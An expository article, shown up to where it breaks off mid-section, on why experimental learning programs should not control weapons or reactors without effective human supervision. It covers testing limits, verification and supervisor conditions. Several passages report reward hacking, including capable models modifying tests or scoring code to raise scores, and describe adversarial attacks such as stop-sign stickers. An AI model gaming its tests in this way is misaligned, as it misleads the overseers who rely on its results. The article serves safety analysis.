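# Human-in-the-loop requirements for learning systems in weapons, reactors and other safety-critical equipment

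## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A human-in-the-loop requirement bars a machine from taking some critical action, such as launching a missile or moving a valve in a reactor, until a person approves it. Control engineers were using the phrase by 1965, when M. J. Pedelty's report for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without, as the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) recounts in *The End of the Loop*. The phrase has since entered policy. For example, a White House framework of 2024 barred US agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

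Machine learning has led to a stricter rule. A learning program whose behaviour nobody has yet established should not control equipment that can kill, and a person able to stop the program must stand between it and the equipment. Much of the dispute over this rule is about what its words mean, beginning with "loop".

### The control loop

A control loop is a repeating cycle of measurement and correction that runs through a sensor, a decision, an actuator and an effect. For example, a program might adjust the flow of coolant, the water that carries heat away from a reactor's core. A sensor measures the water's temperature as it leaves the core. Suppose the reading is 323 °C and the operators have chosen a set point, or target, of 320 °C. The program compares the two numbers and calculates that the flow should rise by 5 per cent, which is the decision. The command goes to an actuator, the part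 that does the physical work, which here is a motor that opens a valve. The effect is that more water passes through the core, each litre picks up less heat, and the temperature falls. The sensor's next reading is 321 °C, and the cycle repeats.

*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists much the same parts: sensors, a controller, actuators such as valves, breakers and motors, and the signals that pass between them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, combine actuator and effect into one step, which they call intervention. They point out that a loop can be too slow for its job, like a thermostat that measures the room once a year. They also stress that sensing has to capture what the last intervention changed, and that it only ever gives a partial impression of the surroundings. This limit matters in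 the coolant program, because if the sensor sticks at 320 °C, the program leaves the valve alone while the core heats up, and an operator who watches only that gauge will also miss the rise in temperature.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a reactor's control program calculates the new flow and displays it, but the valve's motor receives no command until the operator approves. With a human on the loop, the program sends commands by itself while the operator watches and can switch the valve to manual. With the human out of the loop, the program sends commands and nobody is in a position to step in.

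The definitions most often cited for weapons follow the same pattern. They come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's nearest labels for "in the loop" and "on the loop" are "semi-autonomous" and "human-supervised", according to *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC). For reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 contains a scale from 0, where a plant uses no AI, to 4, where an algorithm runs the plant alone. The scale does not use the loop terms, but its upper levels correspond closely to them.

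| Arrangement | Coolant program | Weapon (Human Rights Watch) | Nearest level (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The valve moves only after the operator approves | Selects targets and delivers force only with a human command | Level 2: a person vets and carries out the algorithm's recommendations |
| Human on the loop | The valve moves at once and the operator can take over | Selects targets and delivers force under an operator who can override it | Level 3: the algorithm decides and operates under human oversight |
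| Human out of the loop | The valve moves and nobody can step in | Selects targets and delivers force without human input | Level 4: the algorithm operates without reliance on people |

Level 1 covers programs whose output would not affect the plant's safety or control. The Commission expects that higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny.

An expert group's guidelines for the European Commission, quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's summary *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define human in the loop more loosely than the table does, as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle. An operator who can but need not step in at each cycle meets that definition, even though the valve moves without approval. Under the table's definition, that operator is only on the loop. The guidelines add that human intervention in every cycle is often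 impossible and not necessarily desirable.

More fundamentally, the label depends on which loop one has in mind. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. A driver doing exactly the same things is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including steering and switching the cruise control on and off, but on the loop if it covers only the management of speed and distance. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives a similar case from air combat. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and fires a missile, which then flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar and steers itself to the target. A human is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the guidance.

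DiNapoli concludes that the US Department of Defense should drop the phrase "human in the loop". He objects that the loop's boundaries are hard to find, that the phrase sets no standard for the quality of human involvement, and that it draws attention away from people who shaped the system earlier, in design and testing. A requirement can avoid the boundary problem by naming the action that needs approval. For example, "no valve movement without approval" is clear enough wherever the loop's boundaries are drawn. The objection about quality is harder to answer, because an operator can approve every valve movement without thinking about any of them.

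### How an adviser becomes a controller

An advisory program for a reactor shows a recommended flow on a screen but is not connected to the valve. The operator checks the figure against other instruments, then turns the valve or leaves it alone. A program in direct control is connected to the valve and adjusts it without the operator.

Leaving the program unconnected to the valve protects the plant only if the operator sometimes refuses its recommendations. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are dangerous, and *c* the share of those that the operator catches. Then *e* × (1 − *c*) of all recommendations end in a dangerous valve movement. If one recommendation in a thousand is dangerous and the operator catches nine out of ten of those, the result is one dangerous movement per ten thousand recommendations. If the operator accepts everything, *c* is zero and the rate is one in a thousand,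 the same as if the program drove the valve itself.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describe in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), how human verification could be "effectively bypassed". If a system usually works well, people may come to assume that it is always right and stop monitoring it. The wider tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence is called automation bias. The paper also covers the opposite case, in which staff distrust the system and second-guess everything it produces.

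Advice from an AI system can cause problems even when the system controls nothing. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system analyses a plant's turbine maintenance records and identifies jobs that the operator could cut back. Less maintenance makes spurious turbine shutdowns more likely, and these lead to reactor shutdowns. Each reactor shutdown places a demand on the reactor's safety systems, which nuclear engineers try not to stress unduly.

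Specialists in both weapons and data protection discount human oversight that is only nominal. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if the supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours such weapons, for the view that an operator who rubber-stamps an engagement provides no effective oversight. European data-protection guidance on automated decisions about people, as reported in IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, likewise rejects rubber-stamping and calls for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. That is a sensible minimum, but a reviewer can have both and still approve everything. A better measure is the share of the system's bad advice that the reviewer catches, which an organisation has to test for, for instance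 by inserting known errors into the advice.

### How developers make a learning system

In an ordinary control program, an engineer writes the rules. A rule for a coolant valve might raise the flow by a fixed percentage for every degree above the set point, and anyone who can read the code can check it. A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error.

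Suppose a developer has ten years of plant records, each pairing a set of instrument readings with the valve setting that a skilled operator chose. The program contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for each input. Training software feeds the readings through the program, measures the gap between each output and the operator's recorded setting, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap, repeating this many times. If *x* is the readings, *y* the recorded setting and *f*(*x*; *θ*) the program's output with parameters *θ*, a common method is to search for the *θ* that minimizes the average of (*f*(*x*; *θ*) − *y*)². A hand-written rule may have only one or two parameters, while a neural network, the most common type of learning system today, can have millions, few of which mean anything on their own.

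If there are no good records, the developer can train the program with a reward instead. The program runs a simulated reactor and receives a score for keeping the temperature near the set point, and the training software adjusts the parameters towards values that score well. The developer tests the program after either kind of training. For data-trained systems, the Canadian, UK and US regulators describe a test on independent data, because a program can reproduce its training records almost perfectly and still do badly on readings that were not in its training data.

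A conventional reactor protection system acts when a measurement passes a limit that engineers set in advance. In a trained autonomous system, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, training determines both when the system acts and what it does. This difference matters for supervision because reactor operators can memorise a conventional system's logic circuits and readily notice when one goes wrong, but they have no equivalent diagram of a neural network to learn.

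Machine-learning developers also use "human in the loop" to describe training in which people label examples, or pick out the most useful ones, so that the model improves. This is separate from supervising equipment, because someone who labelled valve records last year is not in the control room to stop the valve when it moves.

Once training ends, the developer can fix the parameters. The resulting "frozen" model doesn't change in use, so earlier test results still apply to it. Other systems keep adjusting their parameters in service. That can be useful, since a plant ages and its operators gain experience, but the three regulators warn that earlier confirmation of such a system's performance "can quickly become obsolete". Retraining a frozen model raises the same issue less often, because the earlier tests were of a program with different parameters.

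### Hazards, envelopes and unproven programs

A safety-critical system is equipment whose failure can kill or injure people or do severe damage. A hazard is a condition of that equipment that can lead to such harm. In the coolant loop, the obvious hazard is a flow too small to remove the core's heat. It is the same hazard whether a jammed valve, a failed sensor or a wrong calculation causes it.

The operating envelope is the range of conditions and actions within which engineers have shown a system to be safe. For the coolant program, it might require a core outlet temperature between 290 and 330 °C, a flow of at least 80 per cent of normal, and valve movements no faster than a stated rate. The envelope therefore limits both the readings at which anyone should rely on the program and the commands it may send. The three regulators suggest having conventional equipment enforce such limits on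 an AI component's inputs and outputs, so that people can trust the whole arrangement and rely less on the component itself.

A system is experimental if nobody has shown that its behaviour meets the safety requirements of its intended use. Safety evidence applies to a particular use, so even an old system can be experimental in a new one. The regulators' paper gives the example of a camera program trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role, which a plant then wants to use in a room full of safety equipment. Even if the program has worked well for years, it is experimental in the new room until someone tests it under the conditions there.

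It is not settled how much evidence would be enough. In September 2024 the same regulators wrote that no method existed for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component within a larger system, and that assurance might have to come from the design of the system around it. On that view, a learning component with a safety function in a reactor could run for years and still be experimental when judged on its own.

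The rule's ban on giving an unproven program control still leaves something for a person to stop, because an experimental system may give advice or issue commands that wait for approval. In both cases, the person must have a real possibility of refusing. It is less clear whether the rule allows a human on the loop. An operator with a manual switch can stop the coolant program, but the valve has already begun to move by the time the operator reaches for the switch. A strict reader of the rule would object that the program can move the valve before the operator approves.

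## Why should an experimental learning program not control a weapon or a reactor?

A valve can move before the operator reaches the switch. How much this matters depends on how often the program moves the valve wrongly, which nobody knows for an experimental learning program. There are six technical reasons to fear that it would do so too often, and a statistical reason why a clean test record rarely rules this out.

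*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted machine-learning accidents by where development had gone wrong: in the objective the designer wrote down, in the difficulty of checking results against that objective, or in the learning itself. It left aside superintelligence and discussed practical faults, mostly using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example. It also argued that a program that only makes recommendations usually has limited potential for harm, while one that controls an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

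### No complete specification

Engineers verify a program by comparing its behaviour with a specification, a written statement of what the program must do. The aviation software standard DO-178C calls for tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. If an inspector finds code with no matching requirement, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be in the program.

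Nobody can trace a trained network in this way, because no requirement specifies the value of any individual parameter. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes CoDANN II, a report on design assurance for neural networks, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, so the paper goes too far when it argues that trained networks break this assumption. The difficulty is that no document specifies the right output for inputs that nobody tried.

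For some tasks, nobody could write a complete specification. Suppose a weapon's camera program has to tell a soldier who is surrendering from one who is raising a rifle. A rule about pixels would have to cover every posture, uniform and kind of light. Developers can't write that rule, so they use labelled pictures, which act as a very incomplete specification. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the lack of specifications for learned components as the reason the safety of control systems that use them is hard to analyse.

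Requirements are easier to state for the coolant program, because engineers can at least specify that the core outlet temperature must stay between 290 and 330 °C. A full set is still hard to assemble. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), safety requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. The paper proposes using large AI models to draft candidate requirements, which people and consistency checks would then validate, but this is a research agenda and not yet an established method.

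### Conditions missing from the training data

Training reduces the average error, so a program can score well even if it handles conditions that are rare in the training data badly. This becomes a problem when those conditions are more common in use than they were in training, which is a case of distribution shift.

Suppose the coolant program is wrong once per 1,000 readings in familiar conditions, but 300 times per 1,000 when a coolant channel is partly blocked. If blocked channels account for one test reading in 10,000, the test shows about 1.03 errors per 1,000. In an ageing plant where they account for one reading in 100, the same frozen program makes about 4 errors per 1,000. The test result was correct for the mix of readings in the test.

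*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by Paul Scharre, describes an example from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the system undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, although a human sentry would have noticed the two giggling under the box. It had learned what walking Marines look like, which worked during training but failed when the Marines moved differently or concealed themselves.

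Amodei and colleagues were especially concerned about silent errors of this kind, where the program gives a bad answer with no sign that anything is unusual. The problem is worse in reactors because accidents are rare. Ten years of plant records consist almost entirely of normal operation, so there is the least data for the conditions in which a wrong valve movement would do the most damage.

### Inputs that someone has altered

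The Marines knew little about the system they were fooling. Someone who can study a network, or train a similar one, can calculate which small changes to an input will change the output most.

The simplest case is a program that computes a score by multiplying each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adding up the results. If an attacker changes every input by a small amount *ε*, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by *ε* × Σ|*w*ᵢ|. For an image with a million pixel values and an average weight magnitude of 0.001, changing each value by 0.01 raises the score by 10. No single change is visible, but all million of them raise the score. Neural networks are more complicated, but they contain many such sums and have the same weakness.

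Physical changes to an object can also mislead a classifier. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues stuck a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in positions they had calculated using a road-sign classifier. A person would still recognise the stop sign, but the classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all of their laboratory images and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

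Developers can add altered examples to the training data, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. The remaining risk depends on who can reach the inputs. A reactor's temperature sensors are inside a guarded plant, so an attacker needs access to the plant or its network. The enemy already controls many of the objects that a weapon's sensors detect, and has good reason to paint, cover or decorate them.

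### Rewards that a program satisfies in the wrong way

Training can teach a program to earn a high reward without doing its job, which researchers call reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and could earn that reward by switching off its own camera. Similarly, if the coolant program's reward depends on one temperature sensor, the program could earn the full reward by setting the valves to send cool water past that sensor while other parts of the core overheat.

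*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) cites the best-known real case, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the developers assumed a program that collected points would also finish the race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players without completing the course.

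Newer systems do this too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that some of the most capable models had raised their scores on programming tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code. A more capable program can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, so greater ability doesn't remove the problem.

A reward can also be harmful because of what it leaves out. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase because doing so does not reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but not for every object that might be in the way. Similarly, a program rewarded only for controlling a plant's temperature might wear out a pump early.

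*The Challenge of Value Alignment* reports two partial remedies from Everitt and colleagues. Richer data make the program less dependent on one faulty source of feedback. Choosing at random among the best-scoring outcomes, instead of always maximizing a single objective, makes the program less likely to settle on a loophole. Neither remedy lets an engineer determine whether a loophole remains.

### Trial and error on equipment that cannot tolerate errors

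A program that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. It commonly does this by choosing a small share of its actions at random. If a program controlling a reactor's coolant valves makes one decision per second and 1 per cent of its decisions are random, it makes 864 random valve movements a day. Most would be harmless in a stable plant, but the program learns that a movement is dangerous only from its results, which may include damaged fuel.

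Developers therefore usually train the program in a simulator, where its errors do no damage. In 2022 researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center published a program that controls the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a device that holds extremely hot plasma in place for fusion experiments. They trained the program entirely in simulation, then ran the finished network on the real machine in Lausanne, so none of the random actions it tried during training reached the coils. However, any difference between the simulator and the machine is a distribution shift, meaning the program faces conditions it wasn't trained on, so the first hours on real equipment still need care.

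The same difficulty is more obvious with weapons. A program can safely learn whom not to shoot by trial and error only in a simulation or on a range, where it won't encounter the civilians of a real town.

### Programs that go on learning

Test results soon go out of date if a program keeps learning in use. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it abusive messages, and Tay began producing abuse of its own, which the tests before its release had not covered. Microsoft withdrew it within about a day because of the abuse.

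Even in conventional software, a well-meant change can break another part of the system. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) repeats a story about the Linux operating system, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to provide a seed for random numbers. In the story, someone noticed this and wrote code to clear the memory, and the random-number generator stopped working properly. Confining the effect of a change is even harder in a neural network, where many parameters affect many outputs.

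Freezing the model removes this problem, but as the plant ages, its conditions are more likely to differ from those a frozen coolant program was trained on. Retraining the program means testing it again, and some regulators have special procedures for products that change after approval.

### How long would a clean test have to run?

None of these mechanisms proves that a particular program is dangerous. The obvious way to find out is to run the program under observation and count its failures. If there are none, the conclusion depends on how long the test ran.

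Let *λ* be the chance that the program fails in any one hour, and suppose that the hours are independent and *λ* stays the same. The chance of one clean hour is 1 − *λ*, and the chance of *n* clean hours in a row is (1 − *λ*)ⁿ, which for small *λ* is very close to e^(−*λn*). Now find the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5 per cent fluke:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *λ* ≈ 3/*n*.

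If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n* per hour, a run of *n* hours without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees such a run can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 3/*n*. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 100 ≈ 4.6. After 1,000 hours without a failure, or about six weeks, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the program fails less than once every 333 hours.

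The requirement for the most critical systems in civil aircraft is far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To support that rate, *n* has to be 3 billion hours. Running day and night, one copy of the program would take about 342,000 years to reach that total, and 1,000 copies would take about 342 years.

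Industrial equipment has lower targets. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, grades each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (weakest) to 4. It limits failures per hour for functions that work continuously, such as keeping coolant flowing, and failures per demand for functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown. The table combines the per-demand limits given by the equipment manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs with Ladkin and Littlewood's figures for the failure-free record needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that each limit is met.

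| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | 30 | below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | 300 | below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
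| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | below 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Even SIL 1, the weakest level, takes 34 years of testing to demonstrate for a continuous function with one copy. A hundred copies would cut that to about four months, which is within reach for a well-funded developer. The levels set per demand are much easier to demonstrate if a tester can trigger the function artificially, but reactor protection targets can be much stricter than those levels. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, give a target of one failure in 10 million demands for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, and one in a billion for the proposed UK EPR. For these targets, the rule would require 30 million and 3 billion demands without a failure, respectively.

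All these figures assume that the program never fails during the test. If it fails once and the tester carries on without changing it, the test must be about 60 per cent longer to support the same claim. If the developers fix the fault, they have a different program, so a cautious tester starts again from zero.

### Earlier calculations for aircraft and cars

The argument that it is impractical to confirm very high reliability by testing predates modern machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a test of one copy would run for over a million years on average before the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.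 They added that complete flight systems are so expensive that a tester can rarely afford more than ten.

They also examined whether developers could predict a program's final reliability from how quickly it improved as they removed bugs. In one experiment, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after developers removed one bug to less than 0.1 per cent after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after they removed 23. But each bug takes longer to appear than the last, and the expected wait for the 23rd alone was 340,000 years.

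Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

The best-known version for learning systems concerns cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same rule, self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take the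 same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Injuries are common enough to measure with far less driving. Americans report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive only about 4 million miles without one to show that it does no worse. Fleets have also grown since 2016, and Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver. A company can therefore collect real evidence on the more common harms, but it collects much of that evidence after the cars are already carrying the public, and the software changes along the way.

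Some safety engineers have criticized the calculation. In a mailing-list exchange (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), Ladkin (2025) complained that Kalra and Paddock's paper mentioned neither of its aerospace predecessors. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, called the paper dated, since later work has explored why such a calculation might not show that a car is acceptably safe. His criticism makes the problem harder, because 275 million clean miles might not be enough.

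### What the calculation assumes

The 3/*n* rule works only if the test conditions match the conditions of use, the program stays the same throughout, the hours of testing are independent of one another, and the tester notices every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in the test must be identical to the mix in future use, not just similar.

They illustrate this with software that stops doing its normal job when a certain combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The old operating records contain no example of this combination because nobody counted maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software fails repeatedly, although the new inputs differ from the old ones in only one point. In a real case they report, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped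 working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

Learning programs are especially likely to violate these assumptions. Under distribution shift, the inputs in use differ from those in the test, and if the program keeps learning in use, it also differs from the program that was tested. For a weapon, the first assumption is almost certain to fail, because an enemy who learns what the tests covered will do something else. A tester could therefore run a target-recognition program on a range for 3 billion hours and still learn little about its failure rate in a war.

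Littlewood and Strigini also observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because designers accept less protection against faults in exchange for more protection against the enemy, which depends on advanced technology. That trade may be sensible for a fighter's flight controls, where the crew bears both risks, but it is harder to defend when a fault endangers bystanders.

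### How far simulation reaches

Computers could shorten the testing by simulating the plant. A thousand machines, each running a simulated plant at 1,000 times normal speed, would get through 3 billion hours of operation in 3,000 hours, or about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They wrote that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment is trustworthy, and whether the "oracle", which decides if each answer was right, is too.

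Suppose the simulator leaves out an event that happens once per million hours in the real plant, and the program handles that event badly. The true failure rate is then at least one per million hours, a thousand times worse than the target of one per billion hours. Running the simulation for longer would never reveal the problem. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, the simulator's developers would need to be sure that they had missed nothing that happens more than about once per billion hours.

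Simulation is much more useful for a simple function that acts rarely. Butler and Finelli showed that test time depends strongly on how often new inputs arrive. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second needs over a million years of testing, while one with a single input per month needs 16 days. They warned that flight controls receive inputs at a fast rate, and that judging an answer can take longer than producing it. But an emergency shutdown function might need only 30,000 simulated demands to reach SIL 4. If each demand took ten minutes, 30 test rigs would finish in a week.

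Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. So the reply succeeds for modest targets and for inputs that engineers can list, but not yet for a camera program that has to work in the open, where the simulator's developers can't list what the camera might see.

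### How far proof reaches

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody thought to test. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes the standard example, in which researchers proved exact safety properties of a neural network for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions.

In networks of this type, each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not, so each neuron is either on or off. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, and a program called a solver can check whether any input in the range breaks the safety property. The number of possible patterns makes a full check difficult. Ten neurons have at most 1,024 patterns, but 300 have up to 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number. Solvers can rule out huge groups of patterns at once, but the worst-case solving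 time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

*Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical limit of such exact methods at a few thousand neurons, far below the size of modern networks. Other tools can handle larger networks by calculating outer bounds on the output, but they sometimes fail to prove a property that is true. Either method might work on a small network that maps a few instrument readings to a valve setting. Neither works for the property that matters in a large image-recognition network, because "never mistakes a person for a tank" is not a statement about numbers that a solver can check.

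*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses a partial workaround for this problem, called a perception contract. For each true position of a car, the contract gives a set of readings that the camera program may produce. The set must include every reading the program does produce in a stated range of conditions. Engineers then prove that the car stays in its lane whichever reading in the set the controller receives. The proof doesn't have to deal with pixels, but it holds only in the stated conditions, and someone still has to show that the camera program meets the contract in them.

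Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. They thought proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. In 2011 they reported that the tools had improved, but that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods for machine learning that found no single method is enough at every level of criticality. Proof covers some of the objectives, while design constraints and monitors that bound an unproven controller cover others.

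### Evidence from before the test

If engineers already have good reason to trust a program, a shorter test might be enough. They can use Bayesian statistics to state a prior belief about the program's failure rate, then update it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a period of failure-free operation justifies. For an observer whose prior represents almost complete ignorance, the chance that a program runs another *t* hours without failure, after *t*₀ hours without failure, is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). After 1,000 such hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000, must believe roughly that before testing begins. Nearly all of the confidence then comes from the prior, which needs evidence of its own.

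One source of evidence about a new program is the developer's record. If a method has produced a good program *n* times out of *n*, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that the next program is good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, so the chance of a bad program is still one in twelve. The calculation assumes the new program resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. It is even harder to judge how far a good record with one network applies to another trained on different data.

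Prior evidence is stronger when it supports the possibility that a program contains no faults. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice is evidence for this kind of perfection, not for any particular failure rate. Their argument can help the case for a short program whose every line an engineer has checked. It does little for a camera program that gets some of its test images wrong, because its developers know that it is not perfect.

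Developers could also strengthen the case before testing through redundancy, by training three separate programs and letting the majority decide. If each program fails on a given input with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3*p*². For *p* = one in a million, that is three in a trillion. At one decision per second, the majority would fail about once in 100 million hours, compared with about once in 280 hours for a single program.

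Butler and Finelli explain why nobody should rely on that figure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Separately trained networks often share training data, so they are likely to share its gaps. Redundancy and a good record improve the odds, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even a combination of such evidence fell well short of the strictest requirements.

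### Nobody proved people or ordinary software either

The most uncomfortable objection is that learning programs are held to a standard that human operators and ordinary software are not. Nobody tests a reactor operator for 300,000 hours, and ordinary software entered aircraft without anyone demonstrating that it would fail no more than once in a billion hours. The limit that Littlewood and Strigini cite for aircraft formally excludes software faults. *Design for Validation* recounts that the British regulator certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner with flight-critical digital controls, even though the regulator's head of avionics admitted that its software could not be fully verified. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, IEC 61508 also assigns reliability levels to functions that depend on software but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets them. It recommends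 development methods instead.

The reply is right about the history, and it is strongest where people do the job badly. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that human error causes over 90 per cent of US crashes. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk of surgery because human surgeons fail fairly often. In such cases, a learning system has to outperform the people it would replace, and a developer might show that with far fewer than a billion hours of testing.

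Human operators also make mistakes, but they have a track record that an experimental program lacks. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so statisticians know the death rate of human drivers precisely. Human errors also vary from one person to the next, whereas every copy of a frozen program has the same faults. If one drone's program mistakes a certain kind of tractor for a missile launcher, then on the same day every other drone with that program makes the same mistake.

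Conventional software can also be short enough for engineers to check in full. Littlewood and Strigini note that a nuclear protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. A rule that shuts the reactor down above a fixed temperature might need only that much code. Where such a rule is enough, the weak evidence behind larger conventional programs does not justify replacing it with a network that nobody can read. No short rule exists for recognising a target in a camera image, so the practical alternative to an unproven network is a person who looks at the image.

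## When can a human supervisor actually prevent the harm?

A person who looks at the camera image prevents harm only if they can tell that the program has picked the wrong target and can stop the weapon before it fires. More generally, a supervisor needs information, competence, time, authority and a working way to stop the machine. The table applies these requirements to an operator who watches a program adjust a reactor's coolant valve.

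| Condition | What the operator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A temperature reading that does not depend on the program | The operator's only gauge uses the same faulty sensor as the program |
| Competence | Enough knowledge of the core to recognise a wrong valve movement | The operator has never run the plant by hand |
| Time | A response that is faster than the damage | The fuel overheats within seconds |
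| Authority | Permission to take over at once | Plant rules require a manager's signature first |
| Means | A switch that still works when the program has failed | The switch sends its signal through the program's own computer |

All five conditions have to hold in the same emergency. If each held independently in 95 per cent of emergencies, all five would hold in only 77 per cent (0.95⁵).

It is hard to give an operator early warning of a fault, because a good controller hides the first signs. Suppose a coolant pump is wearing out. As the flow drops, the program opens the valve further and the temperature stays at 320 °C. An operator who watches the temperature sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open, when the program can no longer compensate. In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) described how automatic control can camouflage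 a failure in this way. She concluded that the automatic equipment should also check for unusual movements and should fail obviously.

### Enough time to act

The time condition is an inequality:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + communication delay < time to harm

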